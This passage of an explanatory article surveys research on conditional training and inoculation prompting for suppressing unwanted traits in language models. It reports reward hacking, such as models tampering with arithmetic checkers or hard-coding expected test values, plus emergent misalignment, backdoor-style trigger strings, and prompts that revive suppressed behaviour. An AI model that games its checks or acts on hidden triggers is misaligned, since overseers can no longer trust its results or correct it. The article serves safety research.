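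The remedies are largely those used in reinforcement learning. Pang and colleagues discuss keeping the model close to one trained by imitation, as a KL penalty does, and repeatedly collecting human judgements of the latest model's outputs. New judgements address the problem more directly because they can correct the labels on outputs that the judge overrates. A KL penalty only slows the model's drift towards such outputs, and it also limits real improvements.

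## Does a model trained on labelled bad outputs behave badly without the label?

When prompted without the label, the model usually behaves much better than one trained on the same outputs unlabelled, but a user who knows the bad label can still elicit the bad behaviour. For example, the feedback-conditional policy's accuracy was 17.1% when it was given an unfavourable critique. Prompts that merely resemble the label can sometimes have the same effect. The most direct tests come from inoculation prompting, a technique from 2025 in which developers train on data with an unwanted trait, put an instruction asking for that trait before each example, and then use the model without the instruction.

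### What the loss leaves open

Conditional training covers only prompts with a label, so its loss doesn't determine how the model answers a plain prompt. Some developers leave the label out of a small share of examples, as Korbak and colleagues did for 1% of text segments. If they pick these examples at random, the ideal model's answers to a plain prompt follow

$$p(\text{good} \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{good}) + p(\text{bad} \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{bad}) = p(y \mid x),$$

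which is the base distribution. A model that trains on its own answers and solves 30% of problems would therefore still solve 30% when the label is missing. If the outputs come from another source, the model's default behaviour picks up that source's faults. A developer who removes labels only from good outputs changes the target for a plain prompt to $p(y \mid x, \text{good})$, which is what most users want.

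A real model uses the same parameters for every label, so training it on outputs with one label also affects its behaviour under other labels. This is probably why training on a weaker model's labelled failures lowered accuracy in the agent experiments.

### Why a label can contain the behaviour

Training on an example changes a model more when the model gives the example a low probability. With the next-token loss, the gradient on the score of each token in the training text has size 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the bad answer to the clock problem begins with "1605", and the model gives this opening a probability of 10% after the plain question and 90% after an instruction to answer wrongly. The gradient then has size 0.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The smaller gradient changes the parameters less, so it has less effect on the model's answers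 to plain prompts.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect as explaining away. Training a model $\pi_0$ to match outputs from a distribution $q$ implicitly gives each output a reward of $\beta \log \big(q(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$. Adding an instruction $s$ to the prompt lowers that reward by

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid s, x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

If the training text always begins with "1605", the reward for this opening falls from $2.30\beta$ to $0.11\beta$.

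Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a rough formula for the result of training. The change in a trait's strength on plain prompts is

$$k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $T^*$ is the trait's strength in the training data, $T_s$ is its strength when the untrained model receives the instruction, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to plain prompts. Take a trait with a strength of 10 in the untrained model and 100 in the data. Ordinary fine-tuning adds 90. With an instruction that already raises the trait to 80, and with $k$ equal to 1, training adds only 20.

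The training instruction also suppresses wanted traits in the model's default behaviour if it elicits them, so it should elicit only the bad trait. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training kept the model's default answers from picking up nearly all of the brevity, and they lost little playfulness. When the training answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also suppressed empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

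### One instruction for a whole dataset

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, the system prompt asked for Spanish, asked for capitals or just described a helpful assistant. The table shows how often the trained models displayed only one of the two traits under two prompts that mentioned neither.

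| Request during training | English in capitals, standard prompt | Spanish without capitals, standard prompt | English in capitals, "Be concise" added | Spanish without capitals, "Be concise" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The untrained model never wrote Spanish without capitals or English with capitals. Asking for capitals during training worked almost perfectly, and the model learned to write in Spanish but not in capitals. Asking for Spanish worked less well, and only 35% of answers under the standard prompt combined English with capitals. In the same experiment with GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well.

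Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad output makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code may also give harmful advice. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this spread for three datasets: insecure code, solutions that cheat on their tests, and statements of unpopular taste in art and music. However, the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, which described malice but not insecure coding.

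The content of the instruction therefore matters. A prompt that mentioned code but not its faults gave no protection, and neither did a meaningless string. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model trained on another model's outputs picked up that model's preference for a particular animal. Naming the animal during training protected against this much better than mentioning a love of animals in general.

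Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of bad data and also measured the skills they wanted the model to have. In one test, they trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on Python functions that cheat by returning the value the visible test expects. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, presumably because it learned format and syntax from the cheating examples. All four instructions worked better than training the model in the ordinary way and then asking it for a general solution at the time of use.

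The other tests gave similar results. Llama 3 8B was trained on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating. An instruction stating this rule recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. When a model was trained on rude Reddit replies, four of five instructions reduced harassment without making its replies less persuasive. Gemma 2B was trained on maths conversations in which the user was always right. Most instructions to assume the user was right made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but slightly reduced its accuracy on that task.

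The wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well in the maths test, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much worse. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that strongly elicit the unwanted trait before training. The correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the trait and how well it protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings, but the measure failed for the Qwen-2 base model, which didn't follow the instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for harmful behaviour often fail to elicit it, possibly because the model refuses.

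### How feedback labels differ

An inoculation instruction is often the same for the whole dataset, so nobody has to judge individual outputs. A feedback label depends on how a judge rated each output, and users normally supply the good label. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly distinguishes inoculation, which stops flawed feedback from affecting the model's behaviour in use, from evaluation labels, which let the model learn how outputs vary with the evaluation.

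This difference matters most for reward tokens. A new token has no effect on the model's outputs at first, so under the explaining-away account it can't contain bad behaviour at the start of training. But the model can learn what the token means when good outputs appear without it or with a different token.

One of Tan and colleagues' datasets comes close to this arrangement. It contains 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts include an arbitrary trigger string and 6,000 secure programs whose prompts don't. They built it to imitate a backdoor attack, in which a secret phrase triggers hidden bad behaviour. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise. A meaningless label can thus confine bad behaviour to prompts that include it, provided the training set also includes good outputs without the label. Adding the label to a prompt is also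 an effective way to elicit that behaviour.

A label can also get its meaning from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice". The model continued to answer in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it answered in German as Bob too. In a version that used capitals instead of German, the Alice prompt was less effective at keeping the trained behaviour out of Bob's answers.

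Varied labels may be less effective at keeping a model from behaving badly without the label. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compared training with instructions drawn at random from sets of different sizes and found that smaller sets protected better. This suggests that critiques with thousands of different wordings would protect less well than a single token marking bad outputs. But the finding only partly applies to critiques, because each critique describes its own output and the random instructions didn't.

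### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The 2025 papers by Tan and Wichers used supervised fine-tuning. That same year, Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning, on models that learned to exploit flaws in their coding tasks. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, telling the models during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

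Results on the exploits themselves are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to tamper with the program that checked their arithmetic. They did so in nearly 100% of attempts with the training instruction and in almost none without it. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites other work from 2026 in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

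Ariana Azarbal and colleagues developed a variant called recontextualization. They sample outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on those outputs paired with a prompt that permits it. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing the prompt can reduce how much models exploit flawed rewards in reinforcement learning. Hindsight relabelling also changes the prompt after sampling, but it bases the new prompt on what the output achieved, while recontextualization makes the same kind of change for every output.

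Changing the prompt after sampling may make the label less effective at containing bad behaviour. In Anthropic's successful runs, the model saw the same instruction during sampling and training. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuned on them, misalignment persisted, especially in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Quark and Hindsight Instruction Relabeling also change the prompt, sampling under the good label and attaching the bad one afterwards. At least early in training, the bad label therefore predicts their bad outputs less well than it would predict outputs sampled under it. The possible effect on containment is an inference from a similar setup, since the experiments with rewritten prompts didn't use feedback labels.

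### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Both groups that introduced inoculation prompting found early signs that the traits remained in the trained models. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could elicit broad misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues studied such triggers systematically and called the result conditional misalignment.

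In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those 90 answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly always prevented this when the test prompt omitted the instruction. (One of ten training runs failed, and the researchers excluded it from the rest of the analysis.) Adding the instruction to the test prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also took on the persona when given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

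The effect on general behaviour was smaller. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 11% to 6% with inoculation and rose to 13% when the instruction was added back. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. So how wide a range of prompts triggers the behaviour depends heavily on the wording used in training.

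Who wrote the training outputs also matters. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly, then put the same instruction before unrelated questions.

| Model in training | Source of the wrong answers | Misaligned answers with the instruction restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
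| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which the developer removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which the developer kept | 3.1% |

After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 no longer became misaligned when given instructions that were harmless or asked for right answers. Reasoning probably helps because it gives a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, for example that the user asked for one. But Qwen3-32B benefited less from reasoning, and training on its own answers didn't substantially reduce its conditional misalignment.

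A special token doesn't rule out these triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a learned token to mark a "quarantine" setting in which bad behaviour belongs. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice with this token in the system prompt, three new prompts without the token all increased misalignment. The token appeared in ordinary sentences about the model's environment, so the model may have learned to respond to those sentences as well. If a reward token stood alone, bad behaviour might appear less often without it.

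Developers can't list every possible trigger, but they can look for likely ones. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts whose internal activations were closest to those of the training instruction revived a trait most strongly. This is only a correlation, so it is better suited to choosing test prompts than to declaring a model safe.

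### Keeping the bad behaviour out of use

The simplest precaution is to put the good label before every prompt, the setup behind most of the good results for conditional training. Its protection is limited, though. When Korbak and colleagues searched for harmful prompts, they kept finding worse ones even with the good token in place. The triggers found in 2026 suggest a further risk when the two labels share most of their wording, as "Generate a correct answer" and "Generate a wrong answer" do. This risk may be smaller in conditional training, which pairs "Generate a correct answer" with good outputs, whereas Dubiński and colleagues' models were never trained on the harmless prompts that triggered bad behavior.

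A second option is to finish training on good data without labels, so that the model also behaves well when a user omits the label. The plain-text cooldown in MeCo shows that this can restore general ability, but that experiment didn't involve bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers nearly vanished under ordinary prompts, but they still occurred 0.41% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, about ten times as often as under ordinary prompts.

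That residue is small, but the final data may need to cover the situations where the bad outputs occurred. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts in Anthropic's study removed misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some agentic ones. Mixing in good data from the start can be even more misleading. When 20% of GPT-4o's training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversations, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts and 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt.

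*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes a more targeted last stage. It restores the inoculation instruction and trains the model to give the same clean answers as it does without the instruction. Applied to feedback labels, this would teach the model to ignore the bad label. The developer could then no longer contrast "good" with "bad" when generating text.

The third option is to remove the bad label. Lu and colleagues point out that each of Quark's reward tokens has its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, so a developer can erase the embeddings of the tokens for toxic text before releasing the model. They didn't test this, but they expect it to make toxic output less likely because the tokens strongly affect how toxic the text is. They acknowledge that it isn't a complete solution.

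Erasing a token's embedding leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including whatever it learned to do in response to that token. Someone with the model's weights could try to learn a replacement embedding. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes similar methods, which train the embedding of a new word to steer a model whose other parameters stay fixed. If users can reach the model only through a company's servers, the company can block the token instead of erasing its embedding.

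Labels in plain English are harder to block, since users have legitimate reasons to write "wrong" or "incorrect". One compromise is to add a special password token to the English label during training and block that token when the model is in use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* calls this password-locked inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a small set of additional weights that elicit the unwanted trait during training. The developer removes these weights afterwards, and users can't type them into a prompt.

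Leaving the bad label available can make misuse easier. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour on request. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests. Lu and colleagues consider the added risk minimal for models with public weights, because a malicious user could already fine-tune them to misbehave without Quark.
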